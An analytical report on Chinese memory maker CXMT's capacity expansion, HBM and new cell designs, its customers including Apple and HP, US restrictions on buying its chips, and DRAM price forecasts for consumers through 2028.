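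### CXMT's HBM programme

HBM would take some of this memory away from ordinary buyers. CXMT has to grind its DRAM dies very thin to stack them, and a single bad layer can ruin the stack. Choe reports that the dies are 56 micrometres thick in Samsung's eight-high HBM3 and 37 micrometres thick in the twelve-high version.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 35% of the dies CXMT makes for eight-high HBM3 pass testing, and that 70% of the stacks then survive assembly. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%. If each layer has the same chance of failing, the assembly success rate falls from 70% for eight layers to about 59% for twelve, which lowers the overall yield to about 20%.

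CXMT is going ahead anyway. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August that it had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited a person who expected limited production to begin by the end of December. The output reported in August was probably samples and trial runs. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* uses the term "risk production", which means running wafers before the process is fully proven, and gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

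None of these reports shows that CXMT has started mass production of HBM. Reuters' sources put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and one said the chips' performance in tests was closer to that of SK Hynix's older HBM3. CXMT has sent customers a standard design and another with changes meant to improve the yield. The sources are anonymous, but their yield figure is close to the estimate Wang and colleagues published for HBM3 four months earlier.

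At yields like these, HBM makes little commercial sense for CXMT while ordinary DRAM is so profitable. The pressure to make it comes from China's AI chip designers, who cannot get enough because the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. Reuters reports that they pay several times the normal price for memory from unofficial channels. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT to use more wafers for HBM, even if that lowers its profit.

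The reported plan to use 60,000 wafers a month for HBM3, which Zuhair traces to the Korean news outlet MK, may be out of date. Wang and colleagues thought in June that CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E. The later reports also suggest this, and in their forecasts HBM takes nearly 60,000 wafers only at the end of 2027.

The table below shows their forecast in wafers per month at the end of each year. The last column is the total minus HBM.

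| End of year | Total capacity | HBM | Left for standard DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 320,000 |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 365,000 |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

On these figures, CXMT's total capacity would grow by 89% in three years, but its standard DRAM capacity would grow by only 54%. More than half of the wafers added in 2028 would go to HBM.

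If CXMT moved 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, buyers of standard DRAM would lose about 94 million gigabytes a month, assuming G4's density and an 80% yield. That is enough memory for nearly six million 16-gigabyte laptops. The same wafers would produce less than a third as much HBM, given a 25% yield and HBM's larger dies.

Counterpoint appears to expect a much smaller HBM programme. It puts CXMT's potential HBM revenue at $2 billion by 2028, if CXMT achieves good yields for twelve-high HBM3. If that is annual revenue, it works out to about $2,000 for each HBM wafer in Wang and colleagues' 2028 forecast. Nomura expects CXMT to earn $14,000 to $15,000 per wafer in 2026. Unless its yields remain very low, CXMT will either use far fewer than 100,000 wafers a month for HBM or earn far more than $2 billion from them.

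### Vertical transistors

Without EUV, CXMT will find it increasingly hard to print finer lines, so it is trying to fit more memory into the same space by changing the shape of the cell. Engineers measure a cell's area in units of F², where F is the width of the smallest feature. The buried-wordline design that CXMT took from Qimonda uses 6F². A vertical-channel transistor, which stands upright beneath the capacitor, reduces the cell's area by a third, to 4F².

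In theory, cutting the cell area by a third would fit 50% more cells in the same space. The number of chips per wafer would rise less, because the control circuits do not shrink with the cells. On a chip laid out like CXMT's G4, only about a fifth more chips would fit on a wafer.

CXMT plans to use the design in a server DDR5 module by the end of 2026, according to TechNode's *CXMT plans next-generation DDR5 server memory using denser DRAM architecture* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *CXMT president says company’s first 4F² DRAM will be a server DDR5* reports that the company has not given speeds or capacities. Putting the module on sale would show that the cell works, but only yields and shipment volumes could show that CXMT can make it cheaply in large numbers.

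Micron doubts that 4F² is worth the trouble, arguing that limits on shrinking the capacitor remove much of the cost advantage (DIGITIMES, *Micron dismisses 4F-squared DRAM as CXMT presses ahead*, 2026). A smaller cell leaves room only for a narrower capacitor, which must be taller to hold the same charge. G5's capacitors are already 45 times as tall as they are wide, and raising that ratio makes them harder to etch and more likely to collapse.

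Micron prefers to keep improving 6F² and then move to 3D DRAM, which stacks layers of cells on a single wafer. Micron can use EUV to shrink its 6F² cells but CXMT cannot, so 4F² could be CXMT's best option even if it is too expensive for Micron. Choe's roadmap for the wider industry has 4F² arriving two nodes after 1c, so CXMT would be attempting it well ahead of that schedule.

### Wafer bonding

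CXMT's other approach is to join two finished wafers face to face, so that copper pads on one connect directly to pads on the other. This lets a maker stack memory on memory, or build the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on the other. *CXMT Could Give Apple One More Reason To Pursue A DRAM Partnership* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, cites a Korea Economic Daily report that CXMT is testing the method on a pilot line in Hefei with older lithography machines.

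Flash memory makers already use wafer bonding at scale. Choe lists four generations of bonded flash from YMTC and one from Kioxia of Japan, all with the memory cells on one wafer and the control circuits on the other. YMTC has shown that a Chinese company can bond wafers in volume. That is weaker evidence for DRAM, which has different cells and needs much faster connections, and a pilot line is still far from mass production.

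Bonding whole wafers also makes faults more expensive, because the maker cannot discard the bad dies first. If 80% of the dies on each of two memory wafers work and the faults fall at random, only 64% of the bonded pairs will have two good dies. Each bonded chip also combines dies from two wafers, so a fab's monthly wafer count would be an even less reliable guide to its memory output. Moving the control circuits off a chip like G4 could nearly double the number of cells on the memory wafer, but much of that gain disappears once the second wafer is counted. The saving comes from making the second wafer on older, cheaper equipment.

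Counterpoint argues that export controls could help CXMT overtake the Big Three by forcing it to adopt such designs early, while its rivals delay them to protect their investment in existing machines. But Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* reports that Micron intends to combine bonding with the newest generation of EUV machines. If bonding becomes standard in DRAM, CXMT may start with more experience, but Micron would still be able to print smaller cells.

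## Who would get the chips

Most of the memory CXMT adds by 2028 will probably go to customers in China. TechRadar gives this as a reason for consumers elsewhere not to get excited about the October forecast. CXMT's sales so far support this expectation. In 2025, customers outside mainland China and Hong Kong provided only 3% of the company's revenue, according to prospectus figures reported by Yicai.

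That figure shows where CXMT's customers are, which is not always where the chips end up. Distributors in Hong Kong ship components across Asia. China also makes more smartphones than any other country, and brands such as Xiaomi and Lenovo sell many of their devices abroad. If someone in India buys a Xiaomi phone with CXMT memory, the chip still counts as a Chinese sale. Some of CXMT's output therefore already reaches foreign consumers, though mostly in Chinese-branded devices.

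### How much memory China needs

Reliable public figures for China's total DRAM demand, and for the share Chinese makers meet, are hard to find, so the estimate here is rough. CXMT shipped about 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025, nearly all to Chinese customers. If China used a quarter of the world's DRAM, a figure assumed here for illustration, CXMT would have met about a third of Chinese demand. With 11–12% of the world's bits, its most likely share in 2028, it would meet just under half.

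On that assumption, China could use everything CXMT makes and still need a lot of foreign memory. CXMT would run out of domestic customers only if China used less than about 12% of the world's DRAM, which is unlikely because China assembles so many phones and computers.

Morningstar also expects China to keep buying from the Big Three, because CXMT's capacity is much smaller than theirs. It thinks the Chinese government will require internet companies to buy a certain amount of CXMT memory but also let them buy foreign memory. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, also mentions mandates to use domestic memory in *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready*, an article reposted by Jim Banks's office (2026). Neither gives the size of any quota.

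### CXMT's Chinese customers

Phone makers have been CXMT's main customers. LPDDR brought in 66% of its revenue in 2025 and DDR 32%. A supply-chain source told Yicai in July 2026 that more than 30% of Android phones sold in China, excluding Huawei's, contained CXMT memory. Others in the supply chain expected the share to approach 50% soon. Both estimates are anonymous, and CXMT did not respond to Yicai's questions about them.

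According to a November 2025 TrendForce study, CXMT became the largest supplier of LPDDR4X, an older type of memory for cheaper phones, after Korean and American makers cut production.

Data centres are taking a growing part of CXMT's output. DDR's share of revenue rose from 32% in 2025 to 46% in the first half of 2026. TrendForce reports that weak phone demand led CXMT to make proportionally less mobile memory. An AI server specialist in Shenzhen told Yicai that their company used to buy from Micron but had greatly increased its purchases from CXMT in 2026. Even within China, then, much of the new memory may go to cloud companies instead of phone and PC buyers.

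CXMT has little to spare for new customers. Orders from Xiaomi, Lenovo, Alibaba Cloud and other Chinese companies already fill its capacity, and some of these customers have long-term contracts, according to ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?*. The article doesn't give the contracts' volumes or end dates, so it is unclear how much of the output planned for 2028 already has a buyer. Nikkei's sources said supplies were hard to secure beyond the current quarter, according to TrendForce's summary. CXMT may have promised its later output to others or be avoiding fixed commitments while prices are rising.

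Chinese companies are short of memory too. ChinaTalk reports that orders at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, have lagged because customers don't order processors when they doubt they can get memory for them. Zafar (2026), in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*, expects Chinese phone makers to get priority for CXMT's chips even if the US government lets Apple buy them.

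### Qualifying a memory chip

A device maker has to test, or "qualify", a new memory chip before using it in volume. DRAM makers follow standards from the industry body JEDEC, which should make their chips interchangeable, but small differences in timing or power use can still cause errors. Engineers run samples with the product's own processors and circuit boards, at high and low temperatures and for long periods. They also check that the factory can keep making chips of the same quality.

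Server buyers have stricter requirements because their machines run all day and a memory fault can affect many users. According to Yicai, their suppliers have to demonstrate long-term reliability, consistent manufacturing and large-scale supply. Approval usually covers a specific chip, so customers that have approved CXMT's G4 memory would still have to test its G5 products.

Apple often asks for more than the standard requires. ChinaTalk expects that Apple's engineers would work with CXMT to make the chips handle heat better and vary less from batch to batch. Some Americans object to this work partly because it would help CXMT. Apple would also have a reason to keep buying from CXMT after the shortage, because it would already have paid for the testing.

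A customer can qualify a chip without ordering it. ChinaTalk argues that the immediate value of qualifying CXMT is bargaining power, because a buyer with another approved supplier can push the Big Three for better terms. The threat to switch is weak while CXMT's fabs are full, since the Big Three know CXMT has few chips to offer. It would become more credible as the new fabs open.

### Apple

Apple's interest in CXMT is the best documented, but the reports describe tests and talks, not a purchase. In late June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Apple was seeking US approval to buy from CXMT (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT*). In early July, the newspaper reported that Apple had begun testing CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China (cited in Constantin, 2026, *Apple starts testing China's CXMT memory chips*).

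In August, the Wall Street Journal cited sources who described Apple's tests of CXMT chips in iPhones and MacBooks and early talks about supplying devices for the Chinese market, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple tests CXMT memory chips for iPhones and MacBooks amid shortage* (2026). US rules allow Apple to buy CXMT's standard chips but not to order custom ones, so it might have to redesign parts of its Chinese models.

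Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, declined to confirm the tests but told the newspaper that the company had to "look at all options". He also said that Apple customises memory very little, which suggests that any redesign would be modest. *Why the US cannot stop Apple buying Chinese memory chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) concludes that Apple could buy standard chips without a licence, because it would not need to share any design information. However, the closer work ChinaTalk describes, in which Apple's engineers help CXMT improve its chips, could involve sharing information that does need a licence.

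The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on 14 August that the administration was "not in favor" of the purchases and that he had told Apple so plainly. Ten days later, *US may give go-ahead for Apple to use CXMT, YMTC memory* (Evans, 2026) described a report that Washington would allow the purchases after President Xi's visit to the US in September, but only for products sold in China. The report relied heavily on one social media post, and neither Apple nor the US government appears to have confirmed it.

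Even with approval, Apple might not get the memory it wants because CXMT lacks spare capacity, according to Yang (2026) in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full*.

### HP, Acer, Asus and Dell

HP, Acer and Asus have gone further than Apple. According to the Nikkei report, all three have begun using CXMT's DRAM in notebooks, but only in small volumes and a limited number of models. CXMT gives priority to Chinese customers such as Huawei, and its prices are about the same as Samsung's.

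The evidence for Dell is much weaker. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026) lists Dell with Apple and HP as companies evaluating CXMT's memory. It appeared nine days after TrendForce's summary of the Nikkei report, which described HP as already using the chips. Both could be right if HP had approved the chips for some models and was still testing them for others.

| Company | Latest reported stage | Products and markets | Strength of the evidence |
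|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Tests and early supply talks | iPhones and MacBooks for China | Reports in two major newspapers; Apple has not confirmed them |
| HP | Limited use | Some notebooks; markets not given | One Nikkei report; Akhter has HP still evaluating |
| Acer | Limited use | Some notebooks; markets not given | One Nikkei report |
| Asus | Limited use | Some notebooks; markets not given | One Nikkei report |
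| Dell | Evaluation | Not given | One commentary article |

Foreign companies will probably treat CXMT as a back-up supplier. Kong expects them to keep buying from several countries to limit political risk. In The Wire China's *Amid a Global Memory Chip Supply Crunch, Is China the Answer?* (2026), SemiAnalysis analyst Ray Wang describes growing interest among US companies but expects geopolitics to make them hesitant.

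### US rules on buying from CXMT

No US rule stops a private company from buying CXMT's standard memory chips, though American companies need a licence to share product information with CXMT. Apple asked the Commerce Department for an assurance that CXMT would stay off the Entity List, which suggests Apple is more worried about future rules than current ones.

The Pentagon first added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list, in January 2025. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), a February 2026 version appeared to remove CXMT, but the Pentagon withdrew it almost immediately and kept the company on the list it published on 8 June 2026.

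CXMT has sued to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). It may struggle to win, because courts generally defer to the government in such cases and the Pentagon has successfully defended its use of the list so far.

The listing limits what the Pentagon can buy but does not ban commercial purchases. A separate law, Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023, applies to every federal agency. It covers CXMT, YMTC and SMIC by name, according to Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table*.

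| Measure | Takes effect | What it means for CXMT memory |
|---|---|---|
| Section 805, ban on contracts | 30 June 2026 | The Pentagon cannot buy from CXMT |
| Section 805, ban on products | 30 June 2027 | The Pentagon cannot buy CXMT's products from others, but can buy devices that contain its chips |
| Section 5949 | 23 December 2027 | Federal agencies cannot buy electronics that contain CXMT chips |
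| Section 5949, temporary exception | Ends 23 December 2028 | Agencies can still buy commercial products that have no alternative source |

Section 5949 matters most to PC makers. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a rule proposed in February, would apply the ban to ordinary off-the-shelf products and even very small purchases. Sellers would have to investigate where their chips come from and certify that their products contain none from the banned makers. If they found a banned chip after winning a contract, they would have 72 hours to report it. The council does not appear to have issued a final rule, but the ban is already law.

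A company like HP or Dell could keep CXMT's memory out of the models it sells to the U.S. government and use it in others. But tracking the chips costs money and mistakes could be embarrassing, so some companies may avoid CXMT in every model they sell in the United States. They would have less reason to avoid it in models sold in Asia.

### What Congress might add

Some members of Congress want to stop private purchases too. In July 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, and the Democrat George Whitesides urged Lutnick not to authorise American purchases of Chinese memory, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Lawmakers want US government to ban memory chips from China*, reports that they also wanted the United States and its allies to ban imports. Such a ban would affect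 CXMT's foreign sales far more than the procurement rules would, especially if it covered finished phones and laptops as well as loose chips.

In a letter to Lutnick, the committee's senior Democrat worried instead that the administration's approach would raise prices and speed up the adoption of Chinese memory (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Congress was also considering adding a formal investigation of CXMT to the annual defence bill, according to a New York Post report summarised by the Korean news site inews24 in late July. The investigation's scope was undecided. The MATCH Act and two other chip proposals were also expected to go into the bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on the website of Jim Banks's office. None of the three concerns American purchases of memory.

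### The senators' case and the buyers' case

On 29 July 2026, seven senators from both parties asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to promise that no Apple product sold anywhere would contain memory from CXMT or YMTC, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*. In their letter, published by Chuck Schumer's office (2026), the senators warn that Apple would come to depend on a company the US government has designated a Chinese military company.

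The senators also make an economic argument. *Schumer Demands Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips*, from Chuck Schumer's office, warns that Apple would set an example for other companies and hurt American memory workers, including those in central New York. Local interests probably play a part. Micron is building fabs in Schumer's state and has its headquarters in Idaho, which two other signatories represent.

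Security is another concern. The FAR Council warns that an adversary could hide malicious hardware or software in a chip during production, and that such changes become much harder to find once the chip is inside a product. The warning is about semiconductors in general and includes no example of tampering by CXMT.

Apple's argument for buying Chinese memory chips is that memory is in short supply. Cook described memory prices as a "100-year flood" on an earnings call the day after the senators' letter. According to MacRumors' *Senators Demand Apple Commit to Not Buying Chinese Memory Chips* (2026), Apple has told lawmakers that it would use the Chinese chips only in devices for China, which would leave more Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron chips for other countries.

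Schumer replied that this limit "cannot be expected to hold", because Apple could start using the chips in the rest of the world with one purchasing decision. Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026) reports that the senators object to using the chips even in devices that never leave China.

Schumer is right that current law would let Apple change its mind. But from December 2027, Apple could not sell iPhones or MacBooks with CXMT chips to federal agencies without an exception or waiver, which gives it a good reason to keep them out of its American models. CXMT's limited capacity makes a worldwide switch even less likely in the next few years. The senators have a stronger case that Apple's orders and engineering could later help make CXMT a better competitor.

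ChinaTalk accepts that American purchases would help CXMT but argues that export controls will hold the company back more than the extra revenue will help it. It also argues that good profits on ordinary DRAM could lead CXMT to put fewer wafers into HBM for Chinese AI chips. That could happen for a while, but the article acknowledges that the same profits would help pay for HBM development.

### Can chips sold in China help buyers elsewhere?

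The main objection to the domestic-market argument is that DRAM is traded worldwide. If Xiaomi buys a million chips from CXMT instead of Samsung, Samsung has a million more chips to sell to someone else. Patrizio (2026) makes this point in *New memory player CXMT begins mass production of DRAM platform*, arguing that CXMT would ease demand even if it sold only in China.

CXMT's prices support the objection because they appear to be close to those of Korean memory. If the Chinese market were cut off from the rest of the world, prices there could be very different. A person familiar with Samsung told Yicai that some of CXMT's phone memory costs only a few per cent less than SK Hynix's equivalent, and a merchant in Shenzhen said that CXMT's chips sometimes cost more than Samsung's. Customers who pay these prices could have bid for Korean memory instead, so extra supply from CXMT should reduce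 competition for it.

CXMT also has many foreign chips left to replace in China. If its share of Android phones there rises from 30% to 50%, a fifth of those phones will switch to its memory, mostly from foreign suppliers. Foreign PC and phone makers could benefit without buying from CXMT or paying to qualify its chips.

The effect depends, though, on CXMT making more chips, not just selling them to different customers. While its fabs are full, any memory Apple buys from CXMT leaves less for Chinese customers. Apple could then use more of its Korean chips outside China, but those Chinese customers would have to look for Korean chips too. Apple's customers might gain, but the total supply of memory would not increase.

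ChinaTalk's estimate that opening the US market could increase the global supply of ordinary DRAM by over 25% has the same problem. It compares CXMT's estimated 240,000 wafers a month for ordinary DRAM with the Big Three's 957,000. But those CXMT wafers already supply customers in China, and they carry fewer bits than the Big Three's. Opening the US market would give American buyers another supplier but would not increase global supply by 25%.

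New CXMT output can also go to uses that free no foreign chips:

- Some Chinese companies have delayed or reduced production because they cannot get enough memory. If they use CXMT's new chips to make more devices, they will buy as much foreign memory as before. The new supply may still stop them from bidding prices up further.
- The Big Three have already cut production of LPDDR4X. More of it from CXMT would help makers of cheap phones, but would mostly fill a gap that the Big Three left.
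- The US restricts sales of foreign HBM to China, so CXMT's HBM would replace few chips that could legally have gone there.
- Chinese companies worried about shortages or new trade rules may keep buying foreign memory and build up stocks.

Even when CXMT's output frees up chips from foreign suppliers, phone and PC makers may not get them. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will use 50–70% of all memory chips made in 2026. A TrendForce analyst told Yicai that servers account for 60–65% of the DRAM market and that their share will reach 70% in 2027. If Xiaomi needs fewer chips from Samsung, Samsung could sell them to another phone maker, or it could use the wafers to make server memory for cloud companies, which will usually pay more.

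If CXMT's output grows by the most likely amount, to 1.8 to 2.0 times its mid-2026 level, while the industry's grows to 1.43 times, the memory CXMT adds will equal about 5–6% of world output in 2028. Suppose all of it replaced foreign chips and servers took 70% of the chips that became available. Everyone else, including phone and PC makers in China, would share the remaining 30%, or less than 2% of world output. That would give them roughly 5–7% more memory than without CXMT's expansion. They would get less if cloud companies outbid them or CXMT moved more wafers to HBM.

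CXMT may be more willing to sell to foreign buyers once the shortage ends, because it will need customers for its new fabs' output. Approved chips will be easy to order. But the Big Three will also have more memory to sell by then, and theirs costs less to make, so foreign buyers could have less need for CXMT's chips.

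## What prices and supply forecasts say about relief for consumers

Memory prices are still rising, though much more slowly than in early 2026. TrendForce expects the contract prices that large buyers pay to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. By then they would be about seven times as high as in the third quarter of 2025, so memory would stay expensive long after prices began to fall. CXMT's new fabs probably won't start the decline but could make it steeper.

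### Contract prices since 2025

TrendForce did not foresee the boom in DRAM prices. In September 2025, it still expected prices to fall in the first half of 2026 (TrendForce, *DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2025). In late October, it raised its forecast for price increases in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 8–13% to 18–23% (TrendForce, *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). A month later, the forecast was 45–50% (SemiMedia, *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply*, 2025).

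TrendForce also raised its forecast for the first quarter of 2026. In January it expected DRAM prices to rise 55–60%. By 2 February it expected a rise of 90–95%, with PC memory at least doubling in price, according to *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). The steepest quarterly rises in earlier booms were around 35%, according to I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

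The table shows TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM, which exclude HBM. The 2027 figures come from a presentation in Seoul on 18 November, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The last column compounds the midpoint of each range, so it is only a rough guide.

| Quarter | Change in contract price | Price level (Q3 2025 = 100) |
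|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | 150 |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | 280 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | 460 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | 530 |
| Q4 2026, forecast | +10–15% | 590 |
| Q1 2027, forecast | +5–10% | 640 |
| Q2 2027, forecast | +3–8% | 670 |
| Q3 2027, forecast | +0–5% | 690 |
| Q4 2027, forecast | +0–5% | 710 |

Revenue figures support a rise of this size. TechRadar reports that Counterpoint found DRAM revenue grew 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4%. If the 4% is also annual growth, the average price per bit rose about 4.5-fold. The table shows a slightly larger increase, which makes sense because it leaves out HBM, whose price rose less.

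Prices rose more slowly in the third quarter because phone and PC makers could not afford much more, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). Even with slower growth, the average contract price would be about 45% higher in 2027 than in 2026, based on the midpoints in the table, because fairly low prices at the start of 2026 bring down that year's average.

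TrendForce's forecasts have been steadier since the summer. Its estimate for the third quarter was the same in October as in July, and its forecast for the fourth quarter has not changed since early October. But its large errors in 2025 came at a turning point in the market, and the forecast for 2028 depends on predicting when another will occur.

Spot prices, which traders pay for immediate delivery, are more mixed. DDR5 modules reached record spot prices in July even as contract increases slowed (Han, 2026, *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs*). The market for older DDR4 was already weaker. By June, buyers were resisting higher quotes, and the price of mainstream DDR4 chips had barely moved (Read, *Memory Spot Price Update*). A month later, second-hand 16 GB DDR4 modules in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market cost over 30% less than at their peak (Read, 2026, *Trendforce*).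 New servers use DDR5, so demand from cloud companies does little to support DDR4 prices.

### What a memory kit costs

A 32 GB DDR5 kit, usually two 16 GB modules, is a common choice for a new gaming PC. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026), an article from the hardware reviewers GamersNexus, reports that the average price of such a kit rose 363% between September 2025 and September 2026. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that the average US price had reached about $675 by late November and was still rising. If both articles cover similar kits, such a kit cost no more than about $146 in September 2025.

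Prices for larger kits rose even more. Burke and colleagues found that the price of a 64 GB kit rose from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 over the same year.

MemRadar (2026), which tracks prices listed on Amazon and Newegg, gives almost the same figure for DDR5 as a whole, a median rise of 361% in the year to 27 September. Its DDR5 index rose 13.7% in the final three months, in line with contract prices. DDR4 fell 7.8% over six months but still cost more than twice as much as a year earlier.

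A careful shopper can pay less than the average price. In Tokyo's Akihabara district, one kit of two 16 GB modules still sold for less than ¥60,000 ($400 at an assumed ¥150 to the dollar) in early November, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少 [11月前半のメモリ価格]*.

If the price of the $675 kit followed TrendForce's contract price forecasts, the kit would cost roughly $730 to $880 at the end of 2027. Shop prices do not follow contract prices exactly, so this range is only an illustration for one product.

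### How a change in supply reaches the shops

When a manufacturer produces more memory, spot prices usually change first. Traders and module makers buy small lots on the spot market at prices that change daily, and they may cut their bids as soon as they expect more chips. But most memory goes to large buyers under contract, usually at a price they renegotiate with the manufacturer each quarter.

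Long-term agreements slow this down. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) describes multi-year deals that limit what makers can charge several US cloud companies. Evertiq reports that price ceilings now cover nearly half of memory purchases. Samsung plans to commit 60–70% of its total capacity to long-term contracts, according to Burke and colleagues, while Micron's 16 agreements cover about 20% of its DRAM.

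Price ceilings in supply agreements protect the buyers that have them, but the agreements also leave less memory for everyone else. They could also delay relief for consumers. If cloud companies must take the chips they have agreed to buy, phone and PC makers will get fewer of those chips when the cloud companies' needs fall.

Old contracts can delay price changes, and the Xbox may be an example. When Microsoft's games division announced higher console prices from August 2026, it said its memory and storage costs had risen more than 2.5-fold and that it expected them to double again by autumn 2027. TrendForce's forecasts imply a rise of only about 30% between the third quarters of 2026 and 2027. Xbox may have been buying on older, cheaper terms, in which case a doubling would bring its costs up to what other buyers already pay.

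Device makers will use up their stocks of expensive memory before cheaper chips go into new products. Phone makers had enough DRAM for 12–14 weeks on average in the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that PC makers are also buying heavily because they expect a shortage in 2027.

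A price cut agreed in January 2028 would reach phones built from about April, and shops some weeks later. Separate memory kits could get cheaper sooner because they need less assembly. Laptop brands might keep part of the saving, at least at first. Dell raised PC prices by 15–20% in late 2025, according to IT之家's *戴尔CEO预警：2027年内存短缺情况将进一步恶化* (2026). It would have little reason to reverse that while its computers still sold well.

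The companies that supply shops are also struggling to get chips. TrendForce reported that in January, large module makers were receiving only 30–50% of the chips they had asked for, while most phone and PC brands could secure 50–70% of their planned supply.

Industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by a further 30–50% for two or three quarters, according to *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). This probably refers to the chips left for module makers and distributors. It can't refer to total output, because TrendForce expects the makers to ship more bits in the fourth quarter.

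### Why CXMT charges the market price

CXMT has about a tenth of the market, so it can't lower the general price by charging less while its fabs are full. Suppose the market price of a chip is $10 and CXMT charges $7. CXMT has no extra chips to sell, so it just earns $3 less on each one. Its customers save $3 a chip or resell the chips for $10, and everyone else still pays $10 for the other nine-tenths of the supply.

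CXMT's gross margin of nearly 90% leaves plenty of room for discounts, but there is little sign that it offers them. TrendForce names CXMT and SK Hynix as leaders in "catch-up hikes" for phone memory in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that both had been charging less than their rivals and were closing the gap. Han reported that the price gap between DDR5 modules with Chinese chips and other DDR5 modules was also narrowing.

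Even smaller makers can charge high prices in this market. In the third quarter, Nanya's revenue rose 59.9% and Winbond's 48.9%, compared with 24.5% for the industry, according to Evertiq. Neither company could have expanded its fabs by half in three months, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices or sales of existing stock.

CXMT would have a reason to discount if it had unsold chips or wanted a large foreign customer to approve its memory. Its state investors could also press it to help Chinese device makers, though that would mainly lower prices within China.

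### When Chinese cloud companies ordered less

Memory that Chinese buyers no longer need may go to North American cloud companies. Early in the fourth quarter of 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned 2027 orders of server DRAM outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly took up that supply, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026).

If CXMT replaces foreign memory in China, cloud companies could buy the chips this frees up, as they did with the capacity from the cancelled orders. Samsung and its rivals could otherwise have used that capacity to make more memory for phones and PCs.

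TrendForce now expects flash memory contract prices to stay flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, about a year before it expects DRAM prices to fall. Flash makers were expanding output, and cloud companies did not absorb the surplus because Chinese orders for data-centre drives fell by more than North American orders grew. This suggests that ordinary DRAM buyers will get little relief until the big American cloud companies stop buying whatever becomes available.

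### How long the shortage could last

The main forecast in TrendForce's latest outlook, published on 27 November, is that conventional DRAM prices will first fall in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). In a weaker scenario, where server makers cut purchases more sharply and companies run down their stocks, prices first fall in the fourth quarter of 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027, EconoTimes reports.

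TrendForce considered the weaker scenario because buyers had become more cautious. Buyers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 in case US policy slowed data-centre construction or Nvidia changed how it finances smaller cloud companies, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Goldman Sachs expects 2027 to be perhaps the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years, according to a headline on the same page, but it is more cautious about 2028 and has cut its target share prices for Samsung and SK Hynix.

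Company executives generally expect a longer shortage. Michael Dell, Dell's chief executive, told investors in September that it would be "probably worse in 2027" (Burke, 2026, *Dell CEO Michael Dell*, CRN). In an October interview with the Wall Street Journal, summarised by IT之家, he said a memory fab takes about four years to build, so he did not expect much new capacity until 2029 or 2030. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, thinks the shortage of memory and hard disks could last more than five years, according to 李 (*戴尔高管：“代理AI”这次不一样，关键组件（主要是内存和HDD）短缺可能持续5年以上*).

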